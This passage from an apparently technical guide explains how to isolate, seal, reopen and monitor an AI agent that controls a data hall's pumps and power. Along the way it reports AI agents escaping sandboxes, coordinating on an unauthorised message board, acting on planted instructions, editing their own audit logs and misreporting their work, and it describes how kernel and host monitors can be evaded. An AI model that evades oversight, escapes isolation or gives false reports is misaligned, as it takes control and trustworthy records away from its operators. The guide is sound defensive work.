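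Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and misuse of services that the policy permits, but all three matter in a data hall. The locked cabinet and the second person have to protect against physical attacks. The host still decides when each virtual machine runs, so a hostile host could deny service by pausing the supervisor, which would block every change the agent needs to make. Misuse of a permitted service includes setting an unsafe pump speed, which the gateway's range check still has to catch.

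Airlock's trusted computing base is also large, since the supervisor's machine contains a complete Linux kernel. But the agent can reach that machine only through the two virtual devices and the firmware, so it has much less to attack.

### A second physical server

The data hall can get much of the same protection by running the supervisor on a separate server. An agent that took over its own server would then have to break into the supervisor's over the network. The extra server adds 0.25% to a hall of 400. The ban on connecting the agent to the server controllers' network still applies.

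Hardware protection is most useful when someone else runs the host. Without it, a company that rents both servers from a cloud provider has to trust the provider's staff and software, which could read the supervisor's memory. The data hall's owners run their own machines, so they need it less, but it would still protect the supervisor's memory from an intruder who took over the host's software. Abdollahi and colleagues also suggest a middle option, in which a network card with its own processor does the supervisor's checks.

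### Zones, conduits and outbound traffic

A separate server achieves little if the agent can contact the pumps directly. The network should block all the agent's outbound traffic except traffic to destinations on a short list. This also makes it harder for the agent to send data out or fetch instructions from a stranger's website. Wang and Zheng explain that the list should specify more than an address and a port, because one internet address can host both a legitimate service and an attacker's.

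One barrier can fail, so a second should be behind it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets this standard for the company's research systems. A single compromise, either of the agent's workload or of a service that supports it, should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Suppose each of two barriers has a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, both fail with a probability of 0.01%. But if one stolen administrator password can open both, and the chance of that theft is 0.1%, the total is

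0.1% + 0.01% ≈ 0.11%

or about eleven times as high. The two barriers should therefore have different administrators' accounts and, if possible, different software.

IEC 62443, the international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, gives a method for deciding where the barriers go. The designer groups equipment with the same security requirements into zones and places checks in the conduits, each conduit being the set of connections between two zones. The designer also gives each zone a target level from 1, for protection against accidents and casual misuse, to 4, for protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

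The method covers the pumps and power switches, which NIST's four zones exclude. In the data hall, the pump controllers belong in one zone because they all carry out any well-formed command. The agent belongs in another because it reads text that strangers can write. The conduit between the two zones must run through the gateway. Any other cable or radio link between them is a mistake, even if it makes maintenance easier.

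### One-way links and air gaps

A data diode uses hardware to keep traffic flowing in one direction, whereas a firewall uses software, which may contain errors. The diode typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a detector at the other, with nothing to send light back. If the fibre runs from the cooling system to a monitoring computer, an intruder who takes over that computer cannot send a command back through the fibre to a pump.

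Ordinary network connections do not work over a diode, because they need the receiver to send back confirmation of what arrives. The sender can instead number each message and send it twice, which is good enough for monitoring. If a sensor sends one reading a second and the link loses 0.1% of messages, sending each reading once loses about one every 17 minutes. Sending each reading twice loses one in a million, or about one every 12 days, if the losses are independent. The receiver can tell from the numbering which reading is missing.

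Control needs traffic in both directions. The agent reads a temperature, requests a new pump speed and reads the temperature again to see the effect. A diode pointing out of the cooling system carries the readings but blocks the commands, while one pointing in carries the commands but leaves the agent unable to check whether the pumps responded. Two diodes in opposite directions carry both, but they also let an intruder send commands and see the results. The protection then depends on the program that checks the messages, as it does with the gateway.

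Airlock's audit method has a similar problem because it holds a connection until the ledger confirms the record, and a diode blocks that confirmation. The hall must either use a two-way link to the ledger or send commands without waiting for confirmation that the record arrived.

An air-gapped system has no network connection to anything outside it. Data still crosses the gap on USB sticks and technicians' laptops, and somebody has to carry in every update. An air gap around the whole hall keeps out remote attackers but leaves the agent and the pumps on the same side of it. If the gap is between the agent and the pumps, the agent can only advise, and an operator has to enter each change by hand.

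After the Hugging Face break-in, Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack that a hardware data diode is standard in high-security tests. A diode is reasonable for a test, where the agent can practise on copies, but an agent that has to run real pumps needs a path to them.

### Security Level 5

The strictest proposals for isolating AI systems come from efforts to prevent the theft of model weights. RAND, a US research organisation, defined five security levels for this purpose in a 2024 report. A system at Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers. Such attackers may get past an air gap. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the possible attack routes, along with signals that leak from the equipment.

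The SL5 Task Force is working out how to build such a system. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, as well as a planned draft standard and roadmap. The first version of the standard concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that SL5 remains possible by 2028 or 2029. It treats the risk that a model might sabotage research or copy itself out as a form of insider threat. Many defences against foreign states would also help against this threat, but the first version contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI.

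Some defences against theft do little for an agent that controls equipment. One is to restrict how fast data can leave the building. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the outgoing link carries one megabit per second. Copying the weights out would take

8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 93 days, which gives the staff time to notice. A 100-byte command to stop a pump would cross the same link in less than a millisecond. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't help either, because the agent does its damage while the model is running normally.

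The right response to an alarm can also differ. Disconnecting everything is usually a safe way to protect weights, but in the data hall it might leave the pumps running at a speed that is no longer right.

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a more basic list for organisations that build or use AI, recommends restricting a model's access to internal services and network resources as a defence against insider threats. For the design stage, RAND also recommends separate networks for sensitive infrastructure, strict physical access and backups of logs that nobody can change. The hall should have all of these. Its designers should also follow the SL5 Task Force in planning the slow work first, because separate cables, cabinets and power circuits are much easier to install before the hall opens.

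### What the laboratories do

The companies that build the most capable models do not confine all their own agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that Anthropic uses combinations of sandboxes and lists of permitted websites for its internal agents, but sandboxes only some of them. OpenAI requires isolation for work that runs code from a model or another untrusted source. The two descriptions are hard to compare because one concerns agents and the other types of work. An agent without a sandbox may also have little access to anything important.

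After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then reviewed the work case by case. In August 2026, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for stronger isolation. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the company now trains its top models on a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes several layers of isolation around this offline environment. The company had its strongest models attack the barriers, and the models still found ways through.

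The data hall can copy part of this. Its agent needs manuals and supplier notices, and an operator can load approved copies into the hall so that the agent never needs a browser. But training is easier to isolate than real work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, discusses sandboxed environments as part of research, while its section on the company's internal use of models covers alignment tests and close monitoring. The hall's agent is more like the agents used internally, because it also does real work.

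Isolation also fails when staff misconfigure it. Charnock and colleagues mention models at Anthropic and Meta that reached the internet this way. Most of what the public knows about these controls comes from the companies. Charnock and colleagues know of no case in which outside assessors with access to a company's internal systems have tested its sandboxes and permissions in advance, and they recommend that such assessments begin now.

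### The layout of the data hall

The data hall's final layout has six zones. The first contains the agent's server and the server that runs the model, and nothing in it can reach the internet. The reader and the actuator each have a small virtual machine on the agent's server, with process restrictions on their tools. They cannot contact each other.

The second zone is the control server, which runs the supervisor, including the gateway, and holds every credential for the equipment. The supervisor gives the reader copies of logs, tickets and manuals, and passes the reader's short findings to the actuator. As in Airlock, the supervisor opens every connection to the agent's server and accepts none from it. It collects the actuator's requests, checks them and sends the permitted commands to the equipment.

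The designer should divide the third zone, the equipment, into separate sections for the pumps, the power switches, the network equipment and the server controllers, so that a fault in one does not spread to the others. The gateway reads the servers' load from the power meters, not through the agent.

The fourth zone is a recorder that stores logs. It receives the gateway's records through one diode and readings straight from the sensors through another. If the gateway logs a pump speed of 70% and the sensors show 40%, an investigator can see the difference. The recorder adds entries but never deletes them on request. Because the diodes carry data only one way, the recorder cannot send back confirmation that it has logged a request. For the few changes that need two people's approval, such as a power cut, one of them can check the recorder's own screen before they approve the request. The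 recorder and the control server are in the locked cabinets that nobody may open alone.

The fifth zone consists of the operators' workstations and jump host, which connect to the control server and the equipment. The sixth contains the locks, cameras and emergency access, which use the separate power circuit and mobile connection. From there, operators can reach the control server and the equipment when the normal route has failed.

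Six zones could have 15 connections between them, and this layout uses eight, not counting suppliers' temporary connections. The agent's zone has only one connection, to the control server. If that server fails, the agent can't change anything, and the pumps depend on their own controllers and the operators.

The operators can test the layout by replacing the agent's server with an ordinary computer and trying to contact every address in the hall and several on the internet. Only the model's server should answer. They should repeat the test after every network change, since one wrong switch setting could connect the agent directly to the pumps.

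## How is the room sealed, and how is it opened again?

Sealing fixes the room in a known state, blocks later changes or leaves evidence of them, and allows only authorised people to reopen the room. It is needed because the network test shows which machines the agent can contact, but not whether someone has replaced a file on the control server so that it no longer runs the gateway the owners approved.

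The data hall needs sealing for three purposes. Before the agent starts, operators check the software, settings and cabinets, then seal them against changes. While the room is running, a security chip ties the control server's secrets to that checked state, so altered software cannot use them. In an emergency, operators close the room, and the agent loses its access until several people agree to restore it.

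### Measured start-up

A server starts in stages. The firmware loads a program called the boot loader, which loads the kernel, which starts everything else, including the gateway. In a measured start-up, each stage computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip on the motherboard. The boot loader U-Boot also keeps a log of these measurements for the operating system, according to its *Measured Boot* documentation.

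The chip combines the hashes in a register:

new value = H(old value followed by measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If the register starts at zero and the three stages have the measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, it ends at

R = H(H(H(0, m₁), m₂), m₃)

Software can add a measurement but cannot set the register to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. Changing any stage, or the order of the stages, changes R. A malicious boot loader could report a false hash for the kernel, but it could not remove its own hash, which the firmware recorded before the boot loader ran. Nothing measures the first piece of firmware, so it has to be part of the trusted computing base.

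A typical chip has 24 registers. UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists what Linux machines record in them, including:

| Register | What it records | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The main firmware | A firmware update |
| 4 | The boot loader | A boot loader update |
| 5 | How the disk is divided | Adding, changing or removing a partition |
| 7 | The Secure Boot settings and certificates | Turning Secure Boot on or off, or renewing a certificate |
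| 11 | The kernel and the files packed with it | A kernel update |

None of these registers covers the gateway's own rules, so the hall should measure the gateway's program, rules and list of permitted servers into another register before the gateway starts. It should leave out values that change from hour to hour, such as a temporary rate limit, because the UAPI Group advises that a register used to release a key should contain only data known in advance.

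### Locking secrets to the measurements

The control server keeps the equipment's credentials encrypted on its disk. The chip can seal the decryption key, which means it releases the key only if chosen registers match the values recorded at sealing. If an intruder replaces the gateway's program and restarts the server, a register no longer matches, so the altered gateway has no credential that a pump would accept. Sealing doesn't protect against an intruder who alters the program in memory without a restart, because the register keeps its old value and the chip has already released the key.

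Legitimate updates also break the seal, because the chip can detect that the software has changed but not whether the change was good. *TPM 2.0 Sealing Policies with wolfTPM* (2026), by the security software vendor wolfSSL, describes a broken seal as expected behaviour after any update to the firmware, boot loader or kernel.

BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, seals its key this way and had such trouble in 2026. Microsoft's *April 14, 2026—KB5082063(OS Build 26100.32690)* (2026), the notes for a Windows Server update, listed a known issue in which some machines with an unusual BitLocker setting could ask for a recovery key once, at the next restart. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) reported that some of HP's April firmware updates could disturb register 7, so that affected computers asked for the key at every restart until a change of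 certificates was complete. Such a request on the control server would leave the gateway without credentials, and the pumps would have to rely on their own controllers until somebody typed in the key.

One of Microsoft's workarounds includes suspending BitLocker and turning it on again, which reseals the key. The hall's staff should do this only after checking the software, because a new seal protects whatever is on the machine at the time, including an intruder's changes.

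A better solution is for the chip to accept any set of values that an authorised person has signed. Intel has published sample code that works this way. The hall's staff could first install an update on a spare server of the same model, work out the new values and have two people sign them. The control server would then restart normally after the update. But anyone who holds the signing key can approve any software, so the key must stay off the hall's network. The staff also need a way to cancel old signatures. Otherwise, an intruder could reinstall an old version with a known fault and the chip would accept it.

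### Attestation

A machine can check its own state through sealing, or have another machine check it through attestation. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier compares the evidence with a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

In the data hall, an operator's workstation could verify the control server. The workstation sends a random number, and the server's chip signs that number together with the register values. Because the number is new each time, an intruder cannot replay an answer from before the break-in. The recorder cannot use this method, because it receives data through a diode and cannot send the number. IETF (2025) describes a one-way method in which the attester (here, the server) sends evidence unprompted, along with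 outside proof that the evidence is fresh, such as a time signed by a separate clock.

For an AI agent, the evidence should cover more than the operating system. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking before each run that the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) match approved versions. The paper tests this only in a simulation, where the checks ran in the same process as the agent's monitor and did not measure the host. An intruder who controlled a real host could falsify the results of such checks.

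*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents in a hardware-protected virtual machine and measures the monitor, the agent's code, the models and the user's inputs. Omega saves time by measuring only the components added since the last check, which matters because models are large. At two gigabytes per second, hashing one terabyte of weights takes 500 seconds, so the hall could do it whenever the model's server starts but not before every request.

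Even a perfect match is weak evidence of what the agent will do next. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) says it is not enough to know that an agent runs on verified hardware. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hijacked authorized agent" on a supercomputer, which obeys planted instructions but passes every identity check because its credentials are valid. If instructions were planted in a log file that the agent read after start-up, the data hall's start-up measurements would still match, because they do not cover that file. An approved model can also make a mistake without being hijacked.

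### Splitting a key among five people

When the chip cannot release the key, people have to supply it. A single keyholder may be unavailable or dishonest. Shamir's secret sharing divides the key into shares held by different people, so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it, but two together learn nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7. The hall picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and forms

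f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² modulo 17

where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Each holder gets the value at a different x. At 1 the value is 15. At 2 it is 33, which leaves 16, and at 3 it is 61, which leaves 10. The shares at 4 and 5 are 14 and 11.

The secret is the value at x = 0. Three points determine a curve of this kind, and for the points 1, 2 and 3 the formula is

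f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 45 − 48 + 10 = 7

If only the first two holders meet, they can work out that the secret is the third share minus 3, modulo 17. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. Real systems use far larger numbers so that nobody can guess the secret by trying every possibility.

If each of the five holders is reachable with an independent probability of 0.8, at least three are reachable 94% of the time, but all five only 33%. Requiring all five would therefore leave the hall's equipment inaccessible most of the time. Requiring three shares is also safer than trusting one person with the whole key. If a thief has a 5% chance of getting any one share, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least three is about 0.1%. These figures are too favourable if a snowstorm keeps several holders at home, or if all five keep their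 shares in the same kind of safe. The machine that combines the shares holds the whole key, so the agent must not be able to reach it.

### One person to seal, three to unseal

HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys for other programs, uses Shamir's method. Vault encrypts its data with one key, that key with a root key, and the root key with an unseal key, which it splits into shares. *HashiCorp Vault* (noble-antwi, 2026) describes setting up a copy that by default created five shares, any three of which can rebuild the unseal key.

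Closing Vault is much easier than opening it, because one operator with root privileges can seal it. Vault then discards the root key from its memory and can no longer read its own data. HashiCorp presents this as a quick way to limit the damage from a detected intrusion.

The data hall should have the same asymmetry, because an unnecessary closure means some hours of manual work, while an unnecessary reopening could give an intruder control of the pumps. A single operator could close the room out of spite, but that is tolerable if the hall's equipment runs safely without the agent.

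Automatic unsealing and unsealing scripts can both undo the protection. Many customers use automatic unsealing, in which a security device or a cloud service supplies the key at start-up. HashiCorp explains that with this option, a sealed Vault stays sealed only until someone restarts it. Other teams write scripts to do the unsealing. In *Pros and cons for automated vault unseal*, Hsiao (2018) recalled an operator who did so because reboots and maintenance required unsealing so often. If a script holds enough shares, one person who controls it can unseal Vault without the three key holders.

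The chip could release the key at an ordinary restart, with three people needed only after an emergency closure or an unapproved change. The staff would then have little reason to write a script. But the emergency closure must also delete the copy of the key that the chip can release, or a restart would reopen the room.

### The root-key ceremony

ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, regularly opens and reseals a room of this kind in public. The room holds the root key, the start of a chain of signatures with which computers check that the address they receive for a web name is genuine. There are two such facilities, in Virginia and California, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) documents the ceremony held in Virginia on 12 November. (IANA is the part of ICANN's work that manages the root key.)

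The key is inside a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without revealing it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides each facility into seven tiers, from the outer doors to the boxes inside the safes. It requires at least two authorised people whenever anyone is in the ceremony room or the safe room behind it. It also divides the means of access:

| Role | What the person holds | What the person cannot do alone |
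|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | The guard key to the deposit boxes | Enter the ceremony room |
| Internal witness | No key or combination | Enter the ceremony room |
| Safe controller | The combination of one of the two safes | Get to the safe |
| Crypto officer | The key to one deposit box, which contains a smartcard | Open the box, or activate the module |
| Recovery share holder | One share of a backup key | Rebuild the backup key |

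The crypto officers and recovery share holders are volunteers from the technical community with no ties to ICANN. A signing ceremony needs at least nine people: an administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers, three crypto officers and a system administrator to handle technical problems.

The ceremony follows a detailed script. The safe controllers open the safes, and the participants take out the module, the smartcards and a laptop, all in numbered tamper-evident bags, which are meant to show damage if opened. In Packet Clearing House's *DNSSEC Key Ceremony Script* (2018), which covers a similar ceremony at another organisation, the administrator reads the numbers aloud so that the others can compare them with the previous record. The laptop starts from a read-only disc. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) shows a script on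 which witnesses enter their initials and the time of each step.

Three of the seven crypto officers then insert their cards, one at a time. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card and publishes it. The protection comes from control of the cards, and the shared PIN is presumably meant to prevent a ceremony from failing because an officer has forgotten it.

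Before the module signs anything, the participants check that they have the right file. Someone they know from the company that sent the file can read its hash to them over a speakerphone, or software can trace the file to the previous request. After the signing, they deactivate the module, seal everything in new bags and return it to the safes. IANA publishes the annotated script, the logs, the hash of the laptop's software and the footage from three audit cameras.

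Ceremonies often depart slightly from the script, and the procedure treats every departure as an incident, from a faulty card to a jammed safe. A crypto officer writing for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, described a 2025 ceremony as the first in two years with no exceptions. The recorded exceptions make the ceremonies more credible, because if the log had shown no faults in two years, people would probably have been failing to record them.

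The system's main weakness is that people have to travel. If the crypto officers cannot come and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells the staff to film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes. ICANN's staff can therefore open the boxes without the officers' keys, but would find it hard to do so secretly.

The data hall's operator should adopt the written script, the initials and times, the comparison of bag numbers, the hash read aloud, the cameras and the written plan for absent key holders. It should also give at least one share to someone outside the company, such as an auditor, so that no manager can order all the holders to reopen the room.

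The size and pace of the ceremony are less suitable for the hall. Ondřej Filip lists one in May 2022 that took 14 people six hours and had a 54-page script. ICANN can work like this because each ceremony prepares about three months of signatures in advance, so a delay of a few days does no harm. The hall's operators may want their agent back the same day. An administrator, a witness, three key holders and a script of a few pages would be enough.

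### How far to trust a physical seal

Bags, stickers and numbered wire seals are weaker than they look. In *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia examined 94 kinds of security seal at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, many of them in use for critical purposes, and learned to defeat all of them. The laboratory reported that the team took four minutes on average to defeat a seal, and that a seal costing a dollar more lasted less than a second longer. The team were specialists with time to practise, and the tests are more than twenty years old, but the hall's operators have no good reason to assume that the seals they buy are much better.

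Johnston, Warner and colleagues argue in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006) that ordinary seals have a basic design flaw. They must preserve the evidence of tampering until someone inspects them, which gives an intruder time to remove it. The paper proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which hold secret information and erase it when someone opens them. To go undetected, an intruder would have to recreate the erased secret rather than remove evidence.

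In the hall, a seal can reveal a careless intruder or a colleague who opened the wrong cabinet, but an intact seal does not prove that nobody has been inside. The locked cabinet, the camera and the second person have to provide most of the protection. Seals are useful only if people check them, so the operators should compare the seal numbers with a list and a photograph at every shift change. IANA's policy sensibly requires staff to treat a key as compromised if they lose track of its package in transit, even if the bag looks untouched.

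### Emergency closure

The following procedure is a design for the data hall, not a published standard. Either operator can start it without asking anyone:

1. **Hand the equipment to local control.** The operator turns a key switch at the control desk. Its separate wiring tells the controllers of the pumps and power switches to ignore the gateway and use their own safe settings. The other operator checks the water temperature and flow.
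2. **Revoke the credentials.** The supervisor stops issuing identity statements to the agent and cancels waiting commands and approved plans. The control server seals its credential store and deletes the copy of the key that the chip can release.
3. **Cut the connections.** The operators unplug the cable between the agent's server and the control server, and close any supplier's connection. The recorder and emergency access stay connected, and the servers stay on.
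4. **Preserve the memory and logs.** The operators pause the agent's virtual machines, copy their memory to a new disk, and save the text that the model had received. They compute a hash of each copy and put the disk in a numbered bag.
5. **Record who acted.** Both operators sign a paper form with the times, the reason, each person's actions and the bag's number.

The order of the first three steps matters because, if the operators cut the cable first, the pumps could stay at a speed that suited the load at night but not the jobs that start in the morning. At full load with the chillers stopped, the water gets too hot in about two minutes, so the key switch should also start the second step automatically. The switch needs its own wiring so that it works even if an intruder controls the gateway.

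Pulling the power plug would stop the agent quickly but erase the servers' memory, which might hold the only copy of a planted instruction. If the supervisor runs in a hardware-protected virtual machine, the operators cannot copy its memory from the host even with the power on, so investigators have to rely on the recorder and on whatever the supervisor itself can export.

Not every alarm justifies a full closure. Li and colleagues built a system that can slow an agent down, withdraw its access to files, suspend it, or terminate it and revoke its credentials. The hall could also have a milder response to one odd request, such as disconnecting the actuator but leaving the reader running. Suspension should come before termination, because it leaves the agent's memory available to copy. An operator who is unsure should choose the full closure, and managers should not punish anyone for a false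 alarm, or the next operator will hesitate.

### Reopening

Reopening the room should be slower than sealing it, and several people should have to agree to it. Investigators first look for the cause, working on copies and comparing the gateway's log with the sensor readings on the recorder. If the gateway received a command that appears nowhere in the model's saved output, somebody may have stolen a credential or altered the software. If the command is there, the text just before it may contain a planted instruction or show that the agent misread a temperature. Approvals and door records may point to an insider. If the attestation evidence matches the approved values, altered start-up software is unlikely to be the cause.

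The staff then check the hash of software stored before the incident against the paper record and rebuild the affected machines from that software. They also reinstall the firmware, including that of the server controllers. They should replace any component they cannot verify. They should not restore the agent's saved notes, which could contain a planted instruction. They also have to correct the original fault, or the rebuilt machines will have the same weakness that caused the closure. Two people sign the new measurements.

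Staff issue new secrets after rebuilding the machines, because an intruder still on a machine could read them as soon as they arrived. Staff must replace every credential the control server held and every key in a file the agent could read. Changing the passwords of 400 server controllers by hand, at two minutes each, would take more than 13 hours, so the hall needs a tested program for this. The key holders receive new shares, and a witness watches the old ones being destroyed. IANA did something similar with old equipment in August 2026, and its *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes a certificate for the destruction of two security modules.

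Finally, the agent gets its access back in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it can move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read copies of logs and measurements | After a day with no attempt to contact a forbidden address |
| 2 | Propose changes, which operators make themselves | After 300 proposals without a harmful one |
| 3 | Restart idle servers and adjust pump speeds, at a quarter of the usual rate limits | After a week without an unexplained request |
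| 4 | Everything it could do before, except what the investigation ruled out | |

The gateway does not need the equipment's credentials until stage 3, so the three key holders should wait until then to unseal them. At that short ceremony, the witness reads the control server's measurements aloud, and the holders compare them with the signed values before entering their shares.

If the agent makes 300 proposals and none is harmful, the owners can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful proposals is below about 1%. At 20 proposals a day, reaching 300 takes 15 days, and the owners will be tempted to skip this stage. They could reasonably shorten it if the cause was a stolen token and the agent did nothing wrong. If nobody has found the cause, the agent should stay at stage 2, where an operator has to make every change.

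## How should the AI's running processes be watched?

Restoring the agent's access in stages works only if the operators know what it has been doing. A day without an attempt to contact a forbidden address is good evidence only if every attempt would have been recorded. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. While handling a request, an agent may start many programs that appear in neither the request nor the reply.

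### What to record

A process is a running program, and its parent is the process that started it. A sub-agent is a helper that an agent starts to do part of its task. The data hall should record at least the following:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Processes and their parents | A temperature tool started a command shell | What an expected program did with bad input |
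| Files opened | The log reader opened a file of keys | What the agent did with the contents |
| Network connections | The agent's server tried to contact a pump | The contents, if the traffic is encrypted |
| Credentials used | Someone used a restart credential for another task | Whether the user was the agent or a thief |
| Requests to the gateway, including refused ones | The agent keeps asking for speeds just outside the range | Commands that reach the equipment by another route |
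| Sub-agents created | The agent gave a task to a helper with wider permissions | Messages that the two exchange through a shared file |
| Computing time | The agent is stuck in a loop, or doing work nobody requested | A single harmful command, which takes almost no time |
| The agent's stated plan | The actions do not match the plan | Anything the plan leaves out or gets wrong |

The row on sub-agents is important because a separate log for each agent might show only small, unremarkable steps, even when the agents are coordinating. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that the agents had coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. The hall should therefore also record which agents exchange data.

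A log needs enough context for an auditor to judge each event. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out five questions for the auditor: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. If a required field is missing, the auditor cannot reach a verdict. For example, an auditor who knows only that the agent restarted server 212 at 03:12 cannot tell whether the restart was allowed, because an operator may have changed the list of permitted servers at 03:30. Each record therefore needs the time, the agent's identity, the task and the version of the rules then in force.

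Storing the records is fairly easy, but finding the few that matter is much harder. If the agent takes 100,000 actions a day and each record is one kilobyte, the hall collects 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year. The model's text adds more, and the six agencies warn that such logs are often repetitive and loosely structured.

### Five places to watch from

Suppose the agent calls a tool that should only read temperatures. The tool starts a script, which opens a file of keys and then tries to contact pump 3. Where a monitor runs determines how much of this it records.

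The software around the model runs inside the agent's own machine and logs prompts, replies and tool calls. The log would show that the model called the temperature tool and that the tool finished normally. The log is the easiest place to find out what task the agent was working on, but it would not show the script unless the script's author had made it write to the log.

A monitor in the machine's kernel would record the script, the file and the attempted connection, because a program needs the kernel for all three. It would not record why the script ran, so the operators might struggle to tell it from a legitimate repair script. They also can't trust the monitor once an agent has taken over the kernel.

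The layer below is the host that runs the agent's virtual machine. Even after the agent has taken over the virtual machine's kernel, a monitor on the host can still record what the machine sends over the network or writes to its disk. But the monitor collects packets and disk blocks rather than named programs and files, so it takes work to reconstruct events. Hardware protection makes this harder, because a processor that keeps a hostile host from reading the agent's memory also blocks a legitimate monitor on that host. Airlock avoids this problem by sending the agent's files and connections through the supervisor.

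A network monitor would record that the agent's server tried to reach pump 3 and that a barrier blocked it. It would miss the opening of the key file, which happened entirely inside one machine. The flow meter would show that pump 3 kept its speed, so the attempt failed, but nothing at the equipment would record the attempt itself.

The hall should start with records from the kernel, the gateway and the sensors. These are on different machines, so an intruder who wanted to hide a command to a pump would have to falsify records in several places. The log inside the agent's machine is still worth keeping to help interpret the other records.

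### The agent's own report

An AI agent usually writes its own audit trail, whereas in an ordinary operating system the kernel writes it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that agents' tools could modify the files that hold this trail. The paper argues that without an independent log, no other defence has a reliable record to check against. An independent log matters even when the agent is not hostile. Replit's agent, for example, was simply mistaken when it told its user that the data could not be recovered.

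Omissions are harder to find than false statements. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose log lists three emails while an independent gateway recorded four. All three entries may be true, and checking them would not reveal the fourth email. The paper recommends comparing the two records in both directions, because an entry only in the agent's log may describe something that never happened, and an entry only in the gateway's log is something the agent left out.

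The same paper points out that agents often record their own approvals. The gateway in the data hall should therefore keep the operator's signature on each approved plan, since a line in the agent's log reading "approved by operator" proves very little.

The gateway's log has a gap too, because it contains only the commands that went through the gateway. Physical sensors can help fill it. Guo and Tomlinson note that the server controllers collect temperature, power draw and fan speed. When server 212 restarts, its power draw drops and then climbs again. If the power readings show a restart that is missing from the gateway's log, either the server crashed or somebody restarted it without going through the gateway.

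Sensors can fail, and an intruder can tamper with them, so it helps that the laws of physics connect their readings. Suppose the gateway's log shows the pumps at full speed, which should move 10 kg of water per second. The power meters show a load of 400 kW, and the water arrives at 30 °C and leaves at 46 °C. The flow must then be about

m = 400 / (4.19 × 16) ≈ 6 kg per second

which means that the pumps are at about 60% of full speed or that one of the readings is wrong. Either way, an operator should go and look. To hide the slow pumps, an intruder would have to change several readings so that they still agreed with one another. This check works only for physical effects, however, and a deleted database changes no water temperature.

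### Watching from the kernel

Most recent systems for watching agents from the kernel use eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into a running kernel. The kernel first checks each program, for instance to confirm that it will finish and use memory safely. An administrator can add or remove these programs without restarting the machine. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that a compromised agent has more trouble tampering with the monitor because the monitor runs in the kernel, apart from the agent's own process.

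*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used eBPF to connect what a model writes with what the machine does. One set of probes copies the messages between the agent and the model where the encryption software handles them in readable form. Another records processes, files and connections. To link a message to an action, AgentSight checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the message, and whether a file name, address or command in the message also appears in the action. A second AI model checks the linked record for anything suspicious.

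The researchers timed a coding agent on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it. With AgentSight, writing code took 4.9% longer, exploring a collection of code 3.4% and compiling it 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. They also described three cases. In the first, a web page with a planted instruction led an agent to send out a system file. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In another, the second model detected that an agent was repeating a failing search without learning from the error. In the third, six agents were delaying one another by locking the same files.

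These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Zheng and colleagues report no false-alarm rate, and a single detected attack could occur with almost any detection rate. AgentSight also copies readable messages, which may contain secrets, so its records need as much protection as the credentials do.

AgentSight can lose the trail when one program leaves a file that an unrelated program reads later. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, built a monitor for this problem. It gives the agent's process a mark and passes the mark on by four rules:

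- A process that a marked process starts is also marked.
- A file that a marked process writes to becomes marked, and keeps the mark if someone renames it.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
- When a marked process ends, its parent becomes marked.

If m is 1 for a marked item and 0 for an unmarked one, reading a file has the effect

m(process) ← m(process) OR m(file)

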